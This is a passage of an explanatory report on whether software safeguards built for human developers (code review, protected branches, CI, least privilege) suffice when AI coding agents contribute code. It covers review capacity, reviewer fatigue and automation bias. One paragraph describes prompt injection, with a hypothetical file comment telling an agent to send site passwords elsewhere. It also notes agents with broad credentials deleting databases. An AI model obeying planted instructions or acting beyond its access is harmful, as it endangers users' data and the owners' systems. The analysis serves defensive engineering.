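# Are software engineering safeguards built for human developers adequate for AI contributors?

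## How a change reaches production, and what the safeguards assume

Software engineering safeguards are the checks on a code change before it reaches users. The main ones are code review, protected branches, automated tests and scans, and limits on what each account may do. They developed around human programmers. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces formal review to a 1976 paper by Fagan on code inspections at IBM, which followed a six-stage procedure from planning to follow-up. Most teams today use a lighter form of review that happens online. Since 2025, a growing share of the changes reviewed this way has come from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and submit the result with little human help. Whether the old checks still work for these agents depends on what each check is for and what it assumes about the contributor.

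### The path of one change

Suppose a developer needs to change a website's login function so that it locks an account for ten minutes after five wrong passwords. The developer first makes a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished changes can't affect colleagues' work. Once the change works on their own machine, they upload the branch and open a pull request (Meta calls this a diff), which submits the change for review before it joins the shared code. Reviewers see which lines the developer added and removed, and a written description of the change's purpose.

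Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds, tests and scans every proposed change. CI catches problems that somebody foresaw, such as code that does not compile, a known insecure pattern, or a change that breaks existing behaviour. If the team already has a test that a correct password still works after four wrong ones, a change that miscounts the wrong attempts will fail that test within minutes. A CI gate is an automated check that must pass before a change can be merged.

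In code review, someone or something other than the author examines the change. Review is meant to catch design mistakes and faults that no test covers. A reviewer of the login edit might notice that it lets anyone lock a customer out by deliberately entering five wrong passwords. The author then revises the code or disputes the objection, and the reviewer approves or rejects the change. Teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code, which matters if the author leaves.

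A protected branch makes the approval compulsory. It is a line of shared code that the hosting service lets people change only if the change meets set rules. GitHub is the largest such service, and its *About protected branches* lists the available rules, which include a minimum number of approving reviews, approval from the designated owner of the affected files, passing checks, and a successful trial deployment. These rules stop changes from skipping the other checks through haste, error or a stolen account. A team can also require someone other than the person who uploaded the latest version to approve it. This enforces separation of duties, the rule that no single party can both make and approve a sensitive change.

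Once the change is approved, the developer can merge it, which means adding it to the shared code; some companies say "land". Two changes that pass their tests separately may still fail when combined, so busy teams use a merge queue, which tests each change against the newest shared code and the changes already waiting. The code then goes out in a release. A fault that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect. If the lockout starts to block legitimate customers, the team can roll back to the previous release or merge a revert, a change that undoes an earlier merged one. Rollback shortens a failure but cannot undo a data leak that has already happened.

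One more safeguard, least privilege, applies along the whole route. It gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. The author of the login edit needs write access to one repository, the project's store of code, but not the password to the customer database. If the author makes a mistake or loses a laptop, those permissions limit the damage.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a large language model (LLM) with a set of tools and a surrounding program, often called the harness. The model only turns text into more text, so the harness runs the tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, such as the account lockout, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message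 or a tool call, such as a command that prints the login file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop handles edits, test runs and error messages, and sometimes repeats hundreds of times for one request before the model returns a final message.

What an agent can do to the outside world therefore depends on its tools and on its credentials, the passwords and access tokens that somebody has given the harness. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, reports that agents often need read and write access to repositories, permission to run commands and install packages, a connection to the release pipeline and, in some deployments, access to cloud infrastructure and live services. The limits on this access can have gaps.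 Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers sit outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

An assistant that suggests code in the editor changes ordinary programming much less than an agent does. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion before it enters the file, and still creates the branch, describes the change and opens the pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* contrasts this with an agent that works in the background, in its own temporary environment, for up to 59 minutes at a time. The agent can also handle the branch, the descriptions and the pull request. It can start on a schedule or in response to a new bug report, with no developer present.

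Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete (L0) to an agent that starts maintenance work on its own under a general policy (L5). Two of the steps between levels change what the safeguards can cover. At L3 the agent begins to run commands, so an error can harm the developer's machine or a build server before there is a pull request to review. At L4 a person no longer approves each step and sees only the finished pull request or the deployed application. The levels describe a way of working, so one product can operate at several levels, such as L2 when a developer approves each set of edits and L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

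### Five assumptions about the contributor

A branch rule works the same way whether a pull request comes from a person's account or a program's. The safeguards depend on people in a less visible way, through five assumptions about how a contributor behaves.

Teams can have a second person review every change only because reading code takes less time than writing it. Even so, Monperrus puts review at 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. An agent may produce the lockout edit in minutes, but a careful reviewer needs as long as before to read it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), a design study with professional developers, notes that code from LLMs also typically arrives in larger sets spread over more files. As a result, either more changes wait for review or reviewers read them less carefully.

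Review also assumes that the author understands the change and can explain it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe the existing controls as built for a person who will be there to answer for the change, whereas an agent's session ends and leaves no colleague to ask. Some agents keep a transcript of their reasoning, but Heander and colleagues warn that the transcript may itself be a confabulation. A human who submits an agent's work could explain it instead, but often does not. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Among those who answered the question, 24% said that at least half the time they met authors who could not explain or justify a change; 49% found this more common than before AI-assisted writing,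 and 26% less common. However, 47% said that pull request descriptions lacking needed context had become rarer, and only 20% said they had become more frequent. Agents probably write good descriptions, but the people who submit their work struggle to answer follow-up questions. These are recollections from one company, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The safeguards also assume that the author and approver are different people with different blind spots. Monperrus calls the idea of a human author with an independent human check "tacit" and argues that it no longer holds once an agent writes the code. The developer who instructed the agent may also review its output, which Heander and colleagues describe as common. That reviewer knows the purpose well but shares any mistake in the original request. Alternatively, a second agent may review the code.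 Monperrus argues for agent review but concedes that if both agents run on models of the same family, the reviewer may miss the kinds of error the author tends to make. The record would then list two accounts for what is effectively one judgement.

Safeguards also rely partly on developers' fear of blame and pride in their work. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) tied the quality of their code to their integrity and their reputation in the team. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that accountability among colleagues works like a social contract, but that when an LLM does the review, engineers are accountable only to themselves. An agent has no career to protect, and its user, who does, may feel less attached to code they did not write. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% agreed that authors now take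 criticism of their code less personally and 12% disagreed. That makes review conversations easier but may also make authors less careful. Reviewers also use an author's reputation to decide how closely to check the code. One interviewee used to read the work of reliable colleagues less strictly but now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's, because the name on it no longer shows who or what did the thinking.

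Teams can restore some of this through rules. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed record for each change that identifies the model, the tools, the session logs and an accountable human owner. They describe the design but don't report using it, and recording an owner's name is a weaker safeguard than having an author who knows the code.

The last assumption is that an author does not obey text found in a file, which was so safe with people that hardly anyone wrote it down. A developer who found a comment in the login code telling the reader to send the site's passwords to a strange address would report it, but an agent may comply. This attack is called prompt injection: text planted in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. It is possible because the loop described above feeds the user's request, the project's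 files and the output of every command into one prompt. Codex labels parts of the prompt with roles that carry more or less weight. However, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, states that an LLM has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that the problem may never be completely fixed. A team also cannot simply tell an agent to ignore instructions in files, because many tools rely on instruction files in the repository to guide the whole session.

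### What counts as adequate

A safeguard may still be adequate even if its assumptions are strained. In this report, a safeguard is adequate if escaped defects and damage per period do not rise with the new volume of changes and the new kinds of failure.

The arithmetic is simple. Let N be the number of changes submitted in a month, p the share of them that carry a defect, and m the share of those defects that the safeguards miss. Then the number of escaped defects is

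E = N × p × m.

If a team submits 1,000 changes a month, one in ten has a defect (p), and the safeguards miss one defect in five (m), then 20 defects reach users each month. If agents triple the volume and nothing else changes, 60 do. To keep the number at 20, the product of p and m has to fall by two thirds, so the agents must write much cleaner code or the checks must miss fewer than 7% of defects instead of 20%. A percentage such as the revert rate, the share of merged changes later undone, may stay flat while the number of bad changes triples.

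Damage should be measured separately from the number of escaped defects, because a defect can be as minor as a misplaced button or as serious as exposed customer records. An agent with broad credentials can also do damage without merging any code, for example by deleting a database.

The harm to customers, such as being locked out of their accounts, depends on the total number of faults, whatever the rate per change. A software company might object that the standard is too strict, because three times the changes may bring three times the useful features, and users could reasonably accept more faults in exchange. Perhaps they would, but the company can make that trade only if it knows that its checks are letting more faults through.

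### The human baseline

The standard compares agents with what came before, and human review was never a thorough check for defects. At Microsoft, only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to potential defects, according to work by Czerwonka and colleagues cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that about 1% of comments address security. These figures suggest that most of the effort goes into style, small improvements and questions about intent. They don't measure how many defects reviewers catch, and a single comment can prevent a disaster.

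The best-known recent failure, in 2024, did not involve an AI contributor. Someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems rely on. It would have let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the preparation, which took more than two years. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and kept contributing useful work. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, and other accounts, probably fake, wrote to him to complain of slow progress and press for a new maintainer. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly.

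Most of these assumptions appeared to hold in the xz attack. Jia Tan worked at human speed, could explain every patch and had a good reputation in the project. The attacker relied on that reputation, and had nothing to lose by ruining it because Jia Tan was an invented person. The malicious code was in binary test files, which people do not read line by line. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so a reviewer of the repository would not have found it. Test versions of several Linux distributions already included the code when Andres Freund, a developer who was not a security researcher, looked into slow logins. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8.

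## Review capacity when agents raise the volume of code

A reviewer can read only so much code in an hour. The best-known older guidance, from a 2006 study of code review at Cisco by the toolmaker SmartBear, is to read fewer than about 500 lines an hour and at most 400 at a sitting. People wrote the code themselves then, so a team seldom produced much more than its members could read. By June 2026, coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). That volume would strain review even if agents' code were as good as people's, because delays in a queue rise much faster than the number of arrivals.

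### How a review queue grows

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle m pull requests a week and n arrive. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mean time between a pull request's arrival and the end of its review is

T = 1 / (m − n) weeks,

as long as n is smaller than m. For a team that can review 50 a week, the formula gives these delays:

| Pull requests arriving per week | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to finish review |
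|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | half a working day |
| 45 | 90% | one working day |
| 48 | 96% | two and a half working days |
| 49 | 98% | five working days |
| 50 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

If a team can review 50 pull requests a week, a 20% increase in arrivals, from 40 to 48 a week, makes the delay five times as long. This happens because pull requests arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save a free hour on a quiet Monday for a busy Thursday. With 40 arrivals, the team has enough spare time to clear each backlog quickly, but with 48 it is still working through one busy spell when the next begins. Above 50, there is no typical delay because the backlog keeps growing. If 55 arrive each week, about 260 are waiting after a year.

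The formula assumes that pull requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also treats the reviewers as one pool that takes pull requests in order and never speeds up. In practice, agents that start on a schedule submit work in batches, which makes the delays longer than the table shows. Often only two or three people know a given part of the code, so other reviewers can't help much even when they are free. But reviewers can also shorten the queue by working late or reading faster when it grows, though they then rest less or review less carefully. The exact delays are only illustrative, but the steep rise near full capacity also appears in much more realistic models.

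The model also counts each pull request once, although reviewers send many back for changes and then have to read them again. If they send back a share r at every reading, and a second reading takes as long as the first, the formula becomes

T = 1 / (m(1 − r) − n),

where m is now the number of readings the team can do in a week, and T leaves out the time authors spend on corrections. With 50 readings and 40 new pull requests a week, sending back one in ten doubles the delay from half a day to a full day. If reviewers send back one in five, the team finishes only 40 a week and the queue never settles. Worse drafts can overload reviewers even if the number of pull requests stays the same.

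### What happened at several hundred firms

The largest study of the bottleneck inside companies is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, an analytics company whose customers connect it to their GitHub accounts, calendars and Jira task trackers. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, the study could use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. This method takes the change at each firm after adoption and subtracts the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted yet or never did. The subtraction removes fixed differences between firms and trends that affect all of them.

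The method works only if early and late adopters would have developed the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because purchases require security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. A firm that rushed through these steps because it expected a busy year would still distort the result.

In the August 2026 version, which covered 718 firms, agents raised the number of lines of code added by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of Jira issues resolved, with an issue resolved once its code is in use. They found no significant increase and could rule out one above 12%. The average issue did not get bigger either, as measured by a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each one. Reviews took longer and involved more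 comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A revision in November changed the sample to 655 firms, extended the data to August 2026 and raised most of the estimates. Woodruff's blog post about the new version, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), reports increases of 44% in lines of code, 35.7% in pull requests and 56.1% in the time from submission to approval. Resolved issues rose by 13.7%, a result that Chen and Stratton call borderline. This weakens the earlier finding of no gain in finished work, and the new estimate is in the range that the August version had ruled out. Even so, finished work grew less than a third as much as lines of code.

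A rise of 35.7% would take the team in the example from 40 pull requests a week to 54, more than it can review. The firms avoided an ever-growing queue partly by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. This shift has a limit, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

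Slow review may not account for the whole gap between code and finished work. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the study, also pointed to slow decisions about requirements, extra testing, and companies using AI mainly for minor maintenance. The longer review times are direct evidence of a bottleneck, but they don't show how much would ship without it.

Bug reports per developer in the study did not change significantly after adoption, even though the volume of code rose, which is some good news for the existing safeguards. Woodruff, who had written days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without reading it, withdrew that claim. He still has reservations because the data include no outages or other incidents, and because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

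### More code or worse drafts

If review has become slower because there is more code to read, a firm needs more reviewing capacity. If it has become slower because agents submit poor drafts, the firm would do better to make authors test and correct the code before anyone else reads it.

Longer pull requests explain little of the delay. In both versions of the study, lines of code grew only slightly faster than pull requests, so the average pull request added about 6% more lines. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the August version, describes the size as flat, reports that requests for changes nearly doubled, and concludes that draft quality is the more likely cause. The November version's 38.6% rise in comments per change also fits this explanation, since overloaded reviewers facing drafts of the usual quality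 would presumably write fewer comments on each.

Direct comparisons of AI and human code also find that AI code takes more review, but the difference is smaller. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to the summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

But the volume of code also matters. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and that the review itself then took 58.5% longer. Flaws in a draft can't delay a reviewer who hasn't opened it yet, so the longer wait must come from reviewers' workload, which includes rereading other people's corrected drafts.

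Firms may also have become stricter. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-generated code caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all of it. Such a rule lengthens the wait and probably leads to more objections, even if the drafts are no worse than before. The data can't fully separate these causes, but volume alone does not explain why reviewers ask for more changes. Volume and rework also make each other worse, as the second formula shows, because a team near its limit can't absorb the few extra rejected drafts that a team with plenty of spare time could.

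### Keeping the queue short by reviewing less

A team can also avoid a long queue by letting some changes through without human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one software company where this happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

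The company reached its target only in the tenth month, when merged pull requests per engineer were 2.31 times their early 2025 level. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Unlike in the Harvard study, pull requests also became longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61. Yet when developers started using AI, the average review time of their pull requests rose by only about 12%.

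Much of the extra work bypassed human reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found that the company's revert rate stayed flat while the number of changes roughly tripled, so the number of reverts roughly tripled too. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports on actual incidents at Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software. Honeycomb went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. Its safeguards seem to have worked about as well on each change as before, but the company still had more failures to deal with.

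Some firms get both longer queues and less review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics, which compared periods of low and high AI use at organisations with 22,000 developers in total. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. These figures deserve less weight than the Harvard estimates because they compare the two extremes within each organisation, and so include the effects of anything else that changed in between.

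It is hard to say which response is typical. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound because the company they studied paid for unlimited AI use and had a public target for merges. In Chen and Stratton's far broader sample, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Automated review may not help those people much. Newman and colleagues found no sign that using it makes the volume easier to handle, though developers may use it because they already face heavy volume.

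### From commits to releases

Research on public GitHub projects shows where else the extra code gets stuck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers, using Microsoft's records to see when each one adopted a tool. They matched every adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because by 2025 many people who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone showed the following levels of activity, relative to what they would have done without the tools:

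| Stage | Activity with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. Review can explain only part of the decline, because by far the largest drop, from 17.3 to 2.5, comes before anyone opens a pull request. Some of the code presumably replaced earlier attempts or never left the developer's machine. Review could contribute to the later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, but a project may also put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates what reached users.

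To describe the bottleneck, the economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI at one stage and human effort at the next. Elasticity here means how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero the two are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless alone. Economists commonly use this formula, here with equal weights for the two inputs:

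Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the code that AI supplies, H is human effort, Y is the stage's output, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because human effort has not changed. The equal weights are just an example. Other weights would change this limit, but any elasticity below one imposes a limit.

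Faster review could therefore be very valuable. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. In their simulation, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Five-year projections from one model are uncertain, especially while the tools change this quickly. Woodruff worries about how managers will react to such numbers. Smaller changes and better tests shorten approval times, but so does approving more code automatically, and managers can't tell from a chart of approval times which of these happened.

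### When the machines become the bottleneck

Volume also strains the systems that store and test code. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and reported more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure is probably a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a company chart that shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average.

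Anthropic found that source control, the system that stores every version of the code, had become its biggest development bottleneck, and that builds and CI had also become constraints. It had been using Git, the standard system, which normally gives each computer a full copy of the project and its history. The history of Anthropic's main branch alone was almost 100 gigabytes, and a compressed working copy was more than 25. CI needs a fresh copy of the code for each job, and Anthropic's CI made about 25 million copies a day, or very roughly a thousand for each merged change. Sending every copy in full would have required moving more than 600 million gigabytes a day.

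The company replaced Git with its own system, Scion. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) explains that Scion runs most operations on central servers and identifies each piece of data by its content, so it needs to store identical pieces only once. Layers of temporary storage supply the data to agents and CI. In exchange, developers lose Git's ability to work offline, but one of Scion's engineers, whom Willison quotes, saw little harm in this because Claude is by far the heaviest user and is always online. Anthropic also built a new code review system, Antique, which had almost completely replaced pull requests by mid-July.

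Seven people built Scion, and the company completed the move from Git in five months. Human review capacity is much harder to expand. If 30,000 changes a day had 61 lines each, the median at the company He and colleagues studied, reading one day's changes at SmartBear's limit of 500 lines an hour would take about 3,700 hours. More than 450 people would have to spend eight hours every day reading code.

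## Fatigue, automation bias and shallow review

Even if a company had enough people to look at every pull request, some of them would approve changes they had not understood. A protected branch records the same approval whether the reviewer spent an hour on a change or ten seconds. Reviewers who pay less attention miss a larger share of the faults, which adds to any increase in escaped defects caused by a higher volume of changes.

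### The cost of a lower catch rate

The earlier example tripled the volume of changes but left the share of missed defects the same. Suppose review also gets weaker. A team handles 100 pull requests a month, 10% of them contain a fault, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. Agents then triple the volume, and the busier reviewers catch only 40%. These figures are illustrative.

| Pull requests | Faulty | Share caught in review | Escapes |
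|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 300 | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| 300 | 30 | 40% | 18 |

Reviewers miss eight more faults a month because of the extra volume alone, and another six because their reviews are weaker. The team has three times as many changes but four and a half times as many missed faults. In practice, CI would stop some of them.

Many companies would not notice if their code reviews became shallow. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, and 24% said they track no review metrics. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

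Reviewers could catch a smaller share of faults because they get tired when the load is heavy, become less alert when faults are rare, rely too much on a machine's output, or lose the cues they once used to decide where to look. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra reviewers would relieve tiredness but might do little about the other three problems.

### Fatigue from load

The most detailed evidence on fatigue comes from Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers at one company before running the survey described earlier there. Most of the interviewees were chosen for their heavy review loads, while the survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The study does not name the company, but Newman was an intern at Microsoft and the three co-authors work there. Of 322 respondents who compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted writing,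 56% felt more mentally drained by it and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% reported less patience and focus, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee, whose managers wanted people to stay in full control of the code, said "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

The survey also asked how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether these had become more or less common since AI-assisted writing:

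| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author should have caught the problems | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
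| The same kinds of mistake appeared across pull requests | 23% | 24% | 32% |

Respondents reported a clearer decline in their own reviewing than in the code. They reported more subtle errors and more authors who could not explain their changes. But they reported no significant change in problems the author should have caught or in missing evidence of testing, and fewer repeated mistakes. This is mildly reassuring, but reviewers who read less carefully also notice fewer problems, so some deterioration could have gone unreported.

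Of the respondents who answered questions about using AI in review, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, which seems to contradict the complaints about thoroughness. The survey assigned most people at random to one of two sets of questions, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the conflict. Perhaps AI makes a given review better than it would be unaided, but reviewers have less time for each because there are more to do.

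Only 9% of the 28,130 people invited to the survey gave usable answers, and 6% finished it. It is hard to know which way this low response rate skews the results, because overloaded reviewers had the most reason to respond but the least time. Because the survey measured how people felt, it can't show how many more faults reviewers miss when they are tired.

The LeadDev survey also suggests that developers review AI-generated code, but not very deeply. According to Kerner, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't cope,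 so these percentages deserve less weight than those from Newman and colleagues.

Large changes were hard to review long before AI agents wrote code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft in which size was among the three biggest challenges of review. It recommends well-known remedies: smaller changes, automated checks before human review, and limits on the length of review sessions. These would probably help with fatigue, but shorter sessions also reduce how much a team can review in a day.

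### When faults are rare

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the classic experiments, people watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these experiments with cancer screening, where the image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. Code review is more like screening, because the reviewer can look at a line for as long as necessary.

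People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when those things stay in view. Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained a target, but 30% when only 1% of trials did (described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

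*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation in which people searching for rare targets demand more evidence before they call something a target, and stop searching sooner. They do not become much worse at telling a target from everything else. In code review, someone who has read fifty sound changes from an agent might assume that an odd line in the login counter is deliberate, or might stop reading after the first file. Mind wandering may matter even more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is the main reason people miss rare targets, based on a comparison of searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people.

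If agents' code improves, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the faults that remain. Fewer faults would still get through in total. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, a person searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500 and 3 if there were 10. The lower catch rate matters more where review is mainly meant to stop a rare disaster, such as a hidden backdoor among thousands of harmless changes.

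All these experiments used visual search tasks. There appears to be no equivalent for code, in which researchers vary the share of faulty pull requests and count how many faults reviewers miss. The effect could be weaker in code review, because reviewers seldom search and find nothing. Even if serious faults are rare, most changes give them something to say about style or structure. Reviewers who approve a faulty change may also not learn of it for weeks, if ever, and this lack of prompt feedback may also weaken the effect. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people shifted towards missing rare targets only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right.

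The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The successful remedy was to add short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right, but it also made people report more targets that weren't there. Having two people search together did not help. A software team could copy the successful remedy by planting known faults in some pull requests, but this would take reviewers' time and probably cause more false alarms.

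### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and found that this bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when the machine does not flag a problem and the person misses it too. A commission error occurs when the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it. Suppose an AI reviewer flags a variable name in the login change but misses that anyone can lock a customer out. A human who corrects the name and approves the change has made an omission error. If the AI reviewer wrongly reports that the counter is off by one and the human insists on a "fix", that is a commission error.

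Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affected experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. They also describe complacency, a related failure in which people monitor an automated process too little because other tasks compete for their attention. A developer with a long review queue and their own code to finish faces the same competing demands. Instructing reviewers to check AI output carefully, as a company policy might, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

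Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested something close to omission errors on code. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. Each developer was asked to review one program from scratch, one starting from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4, and one starting from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as machine output.

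Working alone, developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems. With ChatGPT's review, the median was also 50%, although that review already contained 42% of the problems on average. If people and ChatGPT had found problems independently, the two together would have caught about

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%.

Developers and ChatGPT can't realistically be expected to find problems fully independently, because both tend to find the easy ones. But together they found no more than developers did alone, as if ChatGPT's review had either added nothing or replaced some of the developers' own searching. The comments suggest the latter. Developers commented on 484 different lines in total without help, but on only 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review, mostly in places it had already pointed out.

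The developers checked each comment against the code, so even with the complete list they took as long as they did alone. They focused on what the machine had flagged and had less attention left for what it had overlooked. In one program, for example, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. Reviews done with the machine's help looked more impressive because they listed an average of 11.8 issues instead of 7.7, but the additional issues were mostly minor. Reviewers were about as confident in their work with the machine's help as without it.

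Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has written their own comments. This should keep the person's search for faults independent, but it would not save time. The experiment used short programs that the developers had never seen, and current AI reviewers are far stronger than GPT-4. A stronger reviewer would miss fewer faults, but a person who follows its comments would still tend to miss the faults it missed.

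*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in October and November 2024, in which the company randomly chose whether to show AI-written fixes for reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw more fixes, and engineers explained that they felt responsible for checking them. When Meta showed the fixes only to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, review times did not increase. The reviewers checked the AI's work rather than trusting it too much, but this took time they could have spent on the rest of the code.

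In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

### Suspicion in experiments, approval in practice

Experiments published in 2026 found that reviewers were more suspicious than trusting of code presented as AI-written, although too much trust is also a possible risk. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without.

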